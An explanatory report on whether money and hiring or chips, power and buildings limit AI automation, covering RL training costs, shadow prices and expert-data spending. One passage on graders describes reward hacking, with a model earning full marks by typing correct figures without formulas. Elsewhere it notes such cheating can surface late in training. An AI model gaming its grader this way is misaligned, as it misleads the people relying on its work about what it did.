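# Is AI automation limited by money and hiring, or by chips, power and buildings?

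## What does it take to automate a task with AI?

AI automation means giving an AI model work that people would otherwise do. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general-purpose models on text, then teach them particular kinds of office work, from fixing software to drafting contracts. This teaching requires computing power, researchers, people who know the work well enough to turn it into exercises, and money to pay for all three. Whichever runs short first limits how fast companies can automate more tasks. Some people think the main limits are budgets and how many skilled people a company can hire and organise. Others think they are chips, electricity and construction, or expect research to reduce the need for all of these resources.

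Building a spreadsheet to work out what a company is worth, a task junior bankers do, shows how automation uses each input. Bankers call the spreadsheet a financial model, but this report calls it a workbook to avoid confusion with the AI model that learns to build it. The workbook uses past accounts to make a forecast, then uses the forecast to value the company. Changing one number at the top should update everything below that depends on it. Each assignment in Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), which tests AI models on this work, would take a human expert at least five hours.

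### From raw text to a finished workbook

A developer begins with pre-training, in which software feeds the model a huge amount of text and adjusts the model to predict what comes next. This mainly uses compute, meaning the computing work that AI chips do, or the capacity to do it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large 2024 model, on 16,000 chips for 72 days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the chips needed 27 megawatts of power capacity. They also needed a building and cooling. Researchers spend time choosing the text and designing the model. Bankers contribute only what they have published at this stage.

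Pre-training needs so much text because models have poor sample efficiency, meaning that they need a lot of data to become competent at something. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of word fragments, at least 50,000 times as much.

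The developer next trains the model to reproduce worked examples. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to make them for this task. Each was to submit one workbook a week, along with the matching written request. A reviewer sent back anything faulty before the work entered OpenAI's systems. A hundred people at that pace produce about 5,000 workbooks a year. Expert data means worked examples like these, as well as scoring guides and exercises, made by paid people in a field. This step takes many hours of specialists' work but little compute.

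After that the model can produce a plausible workbook some of the time. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the main method for making it do so reliably. In RL a model attempts tasks, and the developer's software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at the start-ups that supply them, describe the parts:

- The RL environment is the simulated workplace. For the banker's task it could be a copy of Excel with the client's files in it, and one such copy can support hundreds of different tasks.
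- A training task sits inside the environment. It consists of an instruction and a grader, which is a way of scoring the result, usually an automatic one. The grader might compare the finished cells with a reference workbook that an expert built.
- A rollout is one attempt by the model at one training task. The model makes many rollouts of the same task, the grader scores them, and the software makes the better-scoring kind more likely next time.

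This only works if the scores differ, because the software has nothing to compare when every rollout fails or every one succeeds. If the model solves a task with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent rollouts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 64 rollouts, a 2% success rate gives a 73% chance of at least one success. A 0.1% success rate gives only 6%, so the developer will usually have wasted the compute. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 tries. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. This is why worked examples, which raise *p* from near zero, usually come before RL, and why a developer needs a steady supply of new, harder tasks as the model improves.

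A lot of the expert time goes into the grader. If it checks only the final figures, it will give full marks to a workbook in which the model typed in the right numbers and wrote no formulas. A banker couldn't use that workbook to see what happens at a different purchase price. Developers call it reward hacking when a model learns to score well without doing the job, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named it as their top worry. Closing these gaps in the grader takes many rounds of checking.

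So RL needs compute, expert data and researchers' time. Each task can require compute for hundreds or thousands of rollouts, and its expert data typically costs a few hundred to two thousand dollars. Researchers have to choose the mix of tasks and catch bad graders. Some of the successful rollouts are then reused as worked examples for later models, which requires no further work from bankers.

Releasing a model mostly takes staff time, to test it and to build a product that customers can use. Anthropic's *Advancing finance with Claude Opus 4.6* describes how, in early 2026, the company ran the model on about 50 kinds of finance work and improved a version that works inside Excel. The next step is inference, which means running a trained model to do work. For example, OpenAI reports that the finance software firm Model ML uses GPT-5.6 to build complete workbooks from a client's template or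 a blank file.

Inference needs compute for every workbook, and it competes with training for the same chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this trade-off to Dwarkesh Patel in the February 2026 interview *We are near the end of the exponential*. A company orders its compute in advance, perhaps expecting to use half for training and half for customers. If customer demand exceeds its forecast, less compute is left for research.

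### When is a task automated?

In the October 2026 results for a since-replaced version of Vals AI's test, the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 77%. Each workbook took it half an hour and cost $15.93. Google's February entry, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored 53%, and its Gemini 4 Argon reached 75%. Whether the task counts as "automated" depends on whether the word means that a model can do it, that using a model is cheap enough, or that firms have switched to using one.

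Even the first is less clear than the score suggests, because Vals AI gives partial credit. When Fable 5.1 built workbooks from scratch, it passed 89% of the checks on formulas but 64% of the checks on numbers. A correct formula can still return a wrong figure if one of the cells it uses is wrong, and the error then spreads to later calculations. The Decoder reported that investment bankers reviewed the output of several models in the spring of 2026 and found nothing they would submit as it stood. They rated 16% of GPT-5.4's work a useful starting point. Newer models have overtaken those, but a banker still needs to go through a workbook that fails about a third of its numerical checks.

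That matters for the second sense, cost. At the $150 an hour that OpenAI paid its contractors, five hours of expert work costs $750, about 47 times the price of Fable 5.1's attempt. (A junior analyst on salary may well cost a bank less per hour.) Adding one hour of checking at the same rate brings the total for Fable 5.1 to about $166, nine-tenths of which is checking. GPT-6 Luna scored 69% for 14 cents, about a hundredth of Fable 5.1's price, but that hardly lowers the total if its work also needs an hour of checking. The developer also has to recover what it spent on training. *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out that a company can be extremely wasteful in teaching a skill and still profit, because it spreads the cost over billions of uses.

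Dwarkesh Patel suspects that when companies hold back from using AI, it is often because the model can't do the work. In their February interview, he argued to Amodei that an AI can read a firm's entire message archive in minutes, and that copies of a vetted model carry none of the risk of a bad hire. Amodei answered that large companies adopt even easy-to-install tools months later than start-ups do, because the tools have to pass legal, security and compliance reviews. For workbooks, the numerical errors lend Patel's view some support. But both explanations concern tasks rather than whole jobs. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes every job as a bundle of tasks, and a bank that hands its workbooks over to AI still needs someone to do the analyst's other tasks.

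The debate over whether money, people or chips limit automation is mostly about the first two senses. A slow compliance department can delay automation in the third sense, regardless of which input is scarce.

### The two-part claim and its rival

One position holds that money and organisation set the pace. It has two parts:

1. What companies can pay limits how much compute they get. Suppliers could build more if the buyers had the funds.
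2. Models acquire new skills about as fast as companies can pay and organise people to make training tasks.

"Capital" here means money available to invest. Economists also count data centres as capital, and by that definition both sides could agree that "capital is the bottleneck".

The rival position rejects both parts. Its supporters argue that there is enough money for compute but not enough supply, because chip factories, memory production, power supply and buildings take years to expand almost regardless of price. They also argue that nobody has to teach a model every task. Models will learn some tasks through more RL compute and others through transfer, in which training on some tasks improves performance on tasks the model was not trained on. AI systems that do AI research may make still more tasks possible to automate.

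Amodei comes closest to saying that money is the limit. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to order compute before it has the revenue to pay for it. He told Patel that if Anthropic committed to $1 trillion a year of compute from late 2027 and its revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. The risk of misjudging future revenue holds him back, which is a financial limit but different from having no money to spend. His comments also only partly support the claim, because when he explained why Anthropic had not ordered $10 trillion of compute, his first reason was that nobody could produce that much.

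The chip analyst Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave more direct evidence in March 2026. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that for about four months suppliers had refused to sign deals with OpenAI because it didn't have the money, but that they signed once it had raised it.

Others also defend the second part. Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples and scoring guides. Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* calls experts' unwritten know-how the bottleneck to further progress, and its *How to fully automate software engineering* predicts a severe shortage of realistic environments. Mechanize sells RL environments, so it has a commercial interest in this view. Barber and Denain also call making tasks a key bottleneck, although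 one founder told them that finding experts isn't that hard and that the difficulty is managing them and checking their work. The two parts may be difficult to separate in practice. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicts that companies will raise their spending per task on data and on compute in proportion. If so, each extra dollar spent on chips will also require more expert time.

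On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in May 2025, Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken said that existing algorithms could automate white-collar work within five years, given enough of the right data. They said that paying for this data is obviously worthwhile compared with the salaries at stake. They did not name hiring as the limit, and they also said that the United States needs many more power plants.

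Despite the OpenAI story, Dylan Patel sides with those who think physical supply, rather than money, limits compute. He expects memory to be short well before 2030 and the machines that print chips to be the tightest limit by then, but he doesn't expect American power supply to be a serious problem. In 2024, Epoch AI instead expected power to become a limit first, followed by chip production. It also said that whether companies reached those limits would depend on their willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, so its analysis doesn't really rule out money as a limit.

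The most recent support for the rival explanation comes from the chipmaker Nvidia. In August, the company said its customers' forecasts implied that sales would double next year, but it expected growth of only about 70% because its suppliers, especially of memory, could not keep up (Martin, 2026, *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*). In November, it raised its growth forecast to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). The customers' forecasts don't commit them to buy, and customers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need. Still, Nvidia would probably not be turning away business if its buyers had run out of money.

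Part of this disagreement is about timescales. No amount of money will produce another memory chip factory in the next six months. Over several years, though, the number of factories depends on how much buyers commit to early on, so a chip shortage in 2026 may partly reflect caution about spending in 2024.

On skills, the rival view depends on how much training on some tasks improves performance on others. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute the major recent gains to more compute for RL. Amodei says that Anthropic builds environments to help models generalise and doesn't plan to cover every skill. He compares this with the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, OpenAI's early language models, when training on a broad sample of the internet instead of a narrow set of books produced abilities that nobody had trained for. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent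 an intelligence explosion* takes a position in between. It argues that data shortages will slow the early stages of AI-driven AI research but won't stop it from speeding up, or then prevent AI from quickly automating most economic work.

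## How can one tell which input is the bottleneck?

A company may be unable to get enough compute because it has too little money or because there are no chips to buy. To tell which, economists ask what would happen if one limit changed and the others stayed the same.

Suppose a company wants to make as much progress as possible and chooses how much compute, staff time and expert data to use. Its total spending can't exceed its budget. It may also face caps that it can't raise by paying more. Suppliers have only so many chips to offer this year, and the company's managers can supervise only so many people.

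Each limit has a shadow price, which is what loosening it by one unit would be worth to the company. For the budget, call this λ: the extra progress that one more dollar would bring. For a cap, call it μ: the extra progress from being able to buy one more unit, minus the progress the company gives up elsewhere to pay for it. A limit that the company hasn't reached has a shadow price of zero. Once the company has divided its money as well as it can, this holds for every input:

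extra progress from one more unit = λ × price + μ

Dividing μ by λ converts it to dollars. The most the company would pay for one more unit is the price plus μ/λ. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and the company would pay up to $5, the cap on chips has a shadow price of $3 per chip-hour. If the company could rent unlimited chips at $2, it would keep renting until one more was worth only $2, and the shadow price would fall to zero.

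A limit is a binding constraint if its shadow price is above zero, and several can bind at once. The budget is in dollars and the caps are in chips or people, so the fair way to compare them is to raise each by the same percentage, such as 10% more money against 10% more chips.

### What each shortage looks like

Nobody can look up a shadow price, but the shortages should leave different traces:

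- If money is short, lenders and investors turn the company down and it spends nearly everything it has. Suppliers still have chips to sell, at prices not far above their costs.
- If chips are short, buyers queue, suppliers ration, and prices rise far above the cost of making the chips. Buyers have money left over.
- If power or buildings are short, chips arrive and sit idle. Companies pay a premium for any site that already has electricity.
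- If skilled people are short, or the company can't organise them, it has unspent money and runs its chips on poor training tasks. Pay rises, and companies start buying whole firms to get their staff.

OpenAI was short of money when suppliers refused for four months to sign deals with it, and the industry was short of chips when Nvidia couldn't keep up with its customers' forecasts. Both shortages can occur at once. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year and that the industry still wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. It also cited a Bloomberg report that investors had become less keen on OpenAI's shares because the company had spent so heavily on compute.

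Unspent money doesn't reliably show that a company has all the money it needs, because the company can save it for later years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. In a one-year model, this would mean that money wasn't the bottleneck, since λ is zero for a company with cash it can't use. But Anthropic also has to plan for later years. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile, puts its purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, running to 2045. In November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56–63 billion before fees. A company with no use for more money would be unlikely to do that. Over a single quarter, chips probably limit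 Anthropic more than cash does, but over ten years the budget matters too.

### Why scarce chips can look like a shortage of money

When chips are scarce, their price rises and a company's budget buys fewer of them. The company then sees the shortage as a lack of money, and from its own point of view it is right, because with more money it could outbid other buyers.

When ten companies with equal budgets spend everything on a fixed supply of chips, each gets a tenth. If one company doubles its budget, it gets 2/11 of the chips, or 82% more than before, and the other nine each get 9% fewer. If all ten double their budgets, the price doubles and nobody gets more chips. So money can be the bottleneck for each company while chips are the bottleneck for the industry.

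How many more chips extra money buys depends on how much supply responds to price. If a 1% rise in price brings *ε*% more chips, doubling everyone's budget multiplies the number of chips by 2^(*ε*/(1 + *ε*)). With *ε* at 0.1, which might describe a few months, the industry gets 7% more chips. With *ε* at 3, which might describe several years, it gets 68% more. These values are only illustrative, but they show why whether more money would help depends on whose money it is and how soon the chips are needed.

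For example, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, even though its revenue grew by almost half. It had bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term commitments, which Anthropic said "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" on its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It had also taken a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Despite the loss, Anthropic was not short of money. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, more than eight times its operating expenses for the quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

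Scarcity may not be the only reason short-term compute costs more. A supplier that rents out chips for three months risks not finding another customer afterwards, and may charge for that risk, much as a hotel costs more per night than a flat. Without price histories for both short and long contracts, one can't tell how much of the difference would disappear if chips became plentiful.

A cap can also come from an earlier decision about money. taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* argues that Anthropic is likely to suffer for having underestimated how fast demand for compute would grow. The supplier may also be the one short of money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) relays a Reuters report that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which provide data-centre capacity for AI, fell by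 more than 30% in October as investors compared spending on AI infrastructure with revenue. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money for the next building, but the AI company that would have rented it sees only that fewer chips are on offer.

### How AI companies divide their spending

Shadow prices are hard to observe, and accounts are an imperfect substitute because the input a company spends the most on isn't necessarily the most important one. AI companies spend the most on compute, by a wide margin.

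The most detailed breakdown of compute spending is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. Epoch AI used figures that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. It estimates that only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest to experiments, AI-generated training data and other research.

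OpenAI's forecast for training data has been published, but it is older than PC Gamer's report suggests. *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives the figure as $500 million "this year" and presents the forecast as new. Weinberg (2024), however, had already reported the same $14 billion loss for The Information on 9 October 2024, in *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026*. Two days later, Li_Dan (2024) repeated another of the forecasts, a total loss of $44 billion from 2023 to 2028, in *OpenAI Said to See Losses Triple to $14 Billion in 2026*. PC Gamer also assigns the $340 million that OpenAI burned through in six months to "the most recent financial year", but The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show* places it in the first half of 2024.

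The $500 million is a projection for 2024. TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI's Wild Financial Position* lists it alongside that year's other costs of $3 billion for training, $2 billion for inference and $700 million for salaries. The column is a reprint of Kantrowitz's *4 Truths About OpenAI's Wild Financial Position* (2024), published on 18 October 2024. The $500 million covers training data in general, so paid experts may have received only part of it.

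More recent accounts don't list data as a separate cost. Epoch AI has broken down the costs of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, for all or part of 2025. For the third quarter of 2026, Sacra puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at $9.9 billion, and Nolan puts its total operating expenses at $17.5 billion.

| Company and period | Compute | Staff | Data | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
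| OpenAI, 2024 (projected) | $5.0bn (56%) | $0.7bn (8%) | $0.5bn (6%) | $2.8bn (31%) |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $180m (57%) | $48m (15%) | no figure | $86m (27%) |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $192m (62%) | $72m (23%) | no figure | $48m (15%) |
| Anthropic, 2025 (projected) | $6.8bn (70%) | within "other" | no figure | $2.9bn (30%) |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $9.9bn (56%) | within "other" | no figure | $7.7bn (44%) |

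The OpenAI row uses the figures in Kantrowitz's column, where projected revenue of $4 billion and a loss of $5 billion imply total costs of $9 billion. Without the donation charge, compute would be 64% of Anthropic's costs in the latest quarter. For OpenAI in 2025, only total spending is available. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, cites a Financial Times report that puts it at $34 billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. A rough calculation applying that growth to the 2024 estimate gives about $20 billion for 2025, or three-fifths of the total.

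In August 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt* that the ratio of compute to data spending is "something like 20 to 1 or 10 to 1", depending on the company. For Anthropic's latest quarter, that would mean $0.5–1 billion for data, or 3–6% of all its costs. OpenAI's 2024 projections are in the same range, at 10 to 1, or 14 to 1 with Epoch AI's higher estimate for compute. But the ratio depends heavily on what one counts. For example, in 2024 OpenAI expected to spend about as much on data as Epoch AI thinks it spent on the final training runs of its released models.

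### Does a small bill mean a small effect?

Dwarkesh Patel said that the leading AI companies evidently value expert data, because Google was reportedly paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, which sells RL environments. When Greenblatt asked how companies divide their spending between compute and data, Patel agreed that it goes overwhelmingly to compute, but thought this was partly because compute is easier to scale up. Greenblatt considered the split highly relevant to what drives progress. Patel compared data to oil, which he said is 1.5% of GDP even though the economy would stop immediately without it. Greenblatt accepted the point about oil but said it contradicted Patel's argument about Mechanize. He said that if market value does show what matters, compute and hiring employees both look much more important than data.

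Both can be right, because taking all the oil away is a different experiment from having a bit more or less of it. A standard formula, the CES production function, covers both. (CES is short for "constant elasticity of substitution".) Let *C* and *D* be compute and data as multiples of their present amounts, and *Y* the resulting progress:

*Y* = [(10/11) × *C*^*ρ* + (1/11) × *D*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

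The weights come from Greenblatt's 10-to-1 split and leave out staff. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace another, with lower values meaning less easily. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes *Y* = *C*^(10/11) × *D*^(1/11). Halving the data then reduces progress by 6%, since 0.5^(1/11) is about 0.94, and cutting the data to a tenth reduces it by 19%. At an elasticity of 0.5, where extra compute is a poor replacement for data, the same cuts reduce progress by 8% and 45%.

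With no data at all, progress stops completely in both cases, even though data is only a small part of the bill. That is Patel's point about oil. But the same is true of compute, and it doesn't tell a company whether more data would speed it up. At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited data would add only 10%. (If the elasticity were 2, the company could lose all its data and still make 83% as much progress, so whether data is indispensable depends on the elasticity too.)

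Greenblatt's inference works if companies can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price. Then μ is zero, and one more unit of any input brings progress in proportion to its price. A company that spends ten times as much on compute as on data will get ten times as much progress from 1% more compute as from 1% more data, but the extra compute will also cost ten times as much. An extra dollar brings the same progress whether it is spent on compute or data, and the company is limited by its budget.

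Patel's remark that compute is easier to scale up amounts to denying that condition for data. Suppose a company would pay three times the going rate for more expert data of the same quality, but can't get it. Its accounts still show 10 to 1, yet at the margin the data is worth three times what it costs. The right weight for data is then 3/13, not 1/11, and the results change a lot:

| Can the company get more data? | Elasticity | Data halved | Data cut to a tenth | Data doubled |
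| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes, at the going rate | 1 | −6% | −19% | +7% |
| Yes, at the going rate | 0.5 | −8% | −45% | +5% |
| No, though it would pay triple | 1 | −15% | −41% | +17% |
| No, though it would pay triple | 0.5 | −19% | −68% | +13% |

The exact percentages don't mean much, because the elasticities and the factor of three are assumptions and progress has no natural unit, but the differences between the rows matter for the argument. Greenblatt also guessed that losing the last two doublings of expert data wouldn't make a huge difference to AI companies. That loss would leave them with a quarter of the data, which would reduce progress by 12% or 21% if they can buy data freely, and by 27% or 41% if they can't.

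The cap doesn't have to be absolute. If a company has to raise everyone's pay to attract a few more experts, each additional expert costs it more than that expert's own pay. For example, if 1% higher pay attracts 2% more experts, one more expert costs one and a half times their pay. The company will therefore stop hiring while another expert would still be worth more than their pay, and its spending will again understate what data contributes.

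There is little public evidence on which case is closer to the truth. Google's reported price for Mechanize suggests that at least one buyer wanted more than it could easily order from suppliers, but that price would also buy a team and its know-how. On the other hand, PC Gamer reports that OpenAI expected its annual data bill to fall from $500 million to $200 million towards the end of the decade. That would be an odd plan for a company that couldn't get enough data, although the plan dates from 2024.

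A shortage of chips also shows up more clearly in a company's accounts than a shortage of good training tasks. When chips run short, their price rises, and the compute bill can rise with it. When good experts run short, a company may pay the same rate to less able ones, or accept tasks that nobody has checked properly, and its data bill will look normal. If it instead buys less data and spends the money on chips, the ratio of compute to data spending rises, so data looks less important in the accounts just when the company needs it more.

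## What does it cost to teach a model a new kind of task?

AI companies' accounts lump all training data together, so they don't show what it costs to teach a model one more skill. Suppliers' prices are a better guide. Barber and Denain collected some in early 2026 by interviewing 18 people, nine on calls and nine in writing. The sample is small and the figures are mostly what people remembered seeing, but several interviewees agreed on the price range for a single task.

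| What the developer buys | Reported price |
| --- | --- |
| One training task | $200–2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | $20,000, but rarely |
| A simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One supplier's work for a quarter | often six or seven figures |

The website price comes from Kourabi and Patel, who report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. A developer pays for each copy once and reuses it for later models. Using an environment for more tasks lowers its cost per task. With 300 tasks, a $20,000 website adds $67 to each, while a $300,000 copy of Slack adds $1,000, as much as many tasks cost on their own.

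Two founders separately told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. That is roughly what a seller would charge if it expected exclusivity to lose it three or four other customers. Some buyers do share datasets. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relayed a Forbes account of standardised datasets that suppliers can offer to several buyers. Forbes also reported that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. A developer saves money by buying a shared dataset, but its rivals can teach their models the same skills.

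More recent prices are for a different product, companies' internal records. 财闻's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026) reported in August that Mercor, which hires experts to make training data, was seeking to buy code, Slack chats, emails and video meetings from start-ups that had failed or found a buyer, for up to hundreds of thousands of dollars. These records can make a simulated workplace more realistic, but someone still has to write the tasks and graders.

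Tasks may also take more labour to write as models improve. *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* (Palazzolo) describes an expert who could write three or four linguistics tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 model couldn't do, but who found this harder with GPT-5.

### How much compute does one task use?

Mechanize estimated in August 2025 that developers would soon use $2,400 of compute on each task. It started from the $15 that customers paid for a million tokens of output from Grok 4, a leading model at the time. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.) It then assumed 500,000 tokens per rollout, 64 rollouts per task, as in the training of DeepSeek's R1 model, and five training runs that reuse the task:

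500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 rollouts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 training runs = $2,400

The 500,000 tokens per rollout were a forecast. Mechanize was seeing rollouts of around 100,000 tokens and expected them to grow fivefold in a year, in line with a trend Epoch AI had observed. At 100,000 tokens per rollout, all five runs would cost a total of $480.

On Redwood Research's blog in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that training on a hard software task would cost $10 to $1,000. He assumed 100 to 1,000 rollouts, a range that includes Mechanize's 320. They disagree about the cost of a rollout, which Greenblatt put at 10 cents to $1 and Mechanize at $7.50. Greenblatt expected companies to train on many smaller tasks, most of which wouldn't need so much reasoning. He also thought customers might pay three times what the compute costs the developer.

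The right price depends on whether chips are scarce. If customers are queuing, a developer that uses chips for training gives up sales at $15 per million tokens, so $15 is the real cost. If it has spare chips, the cost is closer to what it pays to run them, perhaps $5. At $5, Greenblatt's rollouts would be 20,000 to 200,000 tokens long.

A training run described in Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) fits Greenblatt's range better. Mercor trained an open model, Qwen3.5-397B, on 1,928 tasks from consulting, investment banking and corporate law. On each pass through the tasks, the model made 16 rollouts per task, ranging from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. Even if every rollout had been as long as the longest, one pass would have used about 2 million tokens per task, against the 32 million that Mechanize assumed for one training run. At $15 per million tokens, that would cost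 $31 per task. But several passes would multiply the cost, and Mercor capped rollouts at 160,000 tokens, so this run is weak evidence about the cost of training on tasks that take a model many hours.

A reader of Greenblatt's post thought his estimate was 10 to 100 times too low. The reader assumed 100 training steps with about 100 rollouts each, or about 10,000 rollouts in total. A single task would get all of those rollouts only if every step used that same task. Each of Mercor's training steps covered 16 different tasks with 16 rollouts per task, so most tasks got 16 rollouts over 100 steps.

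Longer tasks needn't cost proportionally more to teach, either. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic told Dwarkesh Patel in May 2025 that models, once they had learned the basics, could practise the hard parts of a task separately, as people do. Tens or hundreds of dollars of compute seems more plausible than thousands for ordinary office tasks, though Mechanize's figure could be about right for long software projects.

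### Do cheap tasks waste compute?

Mechanize argues that a developer about to spend $2,400 on compute for a task would be foolish to skimp on the task itself. It predicted that within about a year AI companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their main models. About five months later, Barber and Denain's interviewees reported $200 to $2,000 per task.

Whether cheaper or more expensive tasks are the better buy can depend on how much the developer spends on compute for each one. Let *d* be the price of a task, *c* the cost of the compute spent on it, and *q* the chance that the task is sound enough to teach the model anything. The cost per useful task is then (*d* + *c*)/*q*. Suppose 30% of $100 tasks are sound, and 80% of $1,000 tasks. (These percentages are invented.) With $2,400 of compute per task, a useful task costs $8,333 if the developer buys $100 tasks and $4,250 if it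 buys $1,000 tasks. With $100 of compute per task, the costs are $667 and $1,375. They are equal when compute costs $440 per task, which is inside Greenblatt's range, so his estimate doesn't show which kind is the better buy.

The argument also assumes that a developer can't find the bad tasks before training on them. If eight trial rollouts, at $7.50 each, were enough to identify them, the developer would pay the $2,400 only for sound tasks. The cheap kind would then cost $2,933 per useful task and the expensive kind $3,725, even with Mechanize's compute figures.

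Trial rollouts make some faults easy to find. Mercor discovered that its PowerPoint tool returned nothing even when it had worked, and that a faulty method of comparing files had made some tasks much harder to learn. Repairs and other improvements to the software around a smaller model raised its average score from 23% to 29% without any training. Trial rollouts are less useful for finding a grader that a model can cheat, because the scores look fine. They may not reveal the problem at all if the model only discovers the trick later in training.

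For code, developers can also generate tasks and discard most of them. Kourabi and Patel describe a project called SWE-rebench, which began with 450,000 proposed code changes from the website GitHub. Software set up each candidate and checked that the right tests failed before the change and passed after it. Only 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5%, passed this check. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, an overview of such methods, argues that nobody can write thousands more tasks by hand for every field. It also warns that a model can do well on generated tasks without improving on tests that people wrote. The method also depends on tests that programmers have already written, whereas a bank's old workbooks don't come with a program for checking whether a new one is right.

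So Mechanize is probably right about expensive tasks whose faults are hard to detect, which include a lot of professional work. It hasn't shown that the average task should cost thousands of dollars.

### What would $1 billion buy?

Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. As an illustration, suppose a developer has $1 billion for tasks and the compute to train on them. If each task takes $1,000 of labour and $2,400 of compute, it can afford

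$1,000,000,000 / ($1,000 + $2,400) ≈ 294,000 tasks.

Labour costs $294 million and compute $706 million. At the $150 an hour that OpenAI paid former bankers, $1,000 buys six hours and 40 minutes of work. The whole set takes 1.96 million hours, or 980 person-years of 2,000 hours each.

The number of person-years this money buys depends heavily on pay. AI Productivity reports that Mercor pays up to $250 an hour to a dermatologist and $45 to a social media marketer. The same money buys about 590 person-years at the first rate and 3,300 at the second. *Feeding the machine* reports that Surge, a competitor, pays around $30 an hour, at which the money would buy about 4,900 person-years.

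If $1,000 is the supplier's price, only part of it reaches the experts. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. At that share, the 980 person-years fall to about 650, which is not many for this industry. *Research Engineer, Environments* (Mercor, 2026), a job advert from July, says that experts on Mercor's platform earn over $4 million a day in total, so Mercor alone pays out $294 million in under 11 weeks.

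Other assumptions change which input takes most of the money:

| Labour per task | Compute per task | Tasks for $1 billion | Compute's share | Person-years at $150 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $2,400 | 294,000 | 71% | 980 |
| $200 | $2,400 | 385,000 | 92% | 260 |
| $2,000 | $2,400 | 227,000 | 55% | 1,500 |
| $20,000 | $2,400 | 45,000 | 11% | 3,000 |
| $1,000 | $100 | 909,000 | 9% | 3,000 |
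| $1,000 | $10,000 | 91,000 | 91% | 300 |

If Mechanize is right about rollouts, compute accounts for more than half of the spending across the usual range of task prices. If Greenblatt's middle range is right, labour accounts for nearly all of it. The split also depends on how often a task is reused, because the developer pays for the labour once but for the compute in every training run. On Mechanize's figures, a $1,000 task costs more than twice as much as the compute for its first training run, but by the third run total compute spending exceeds the price of the task.

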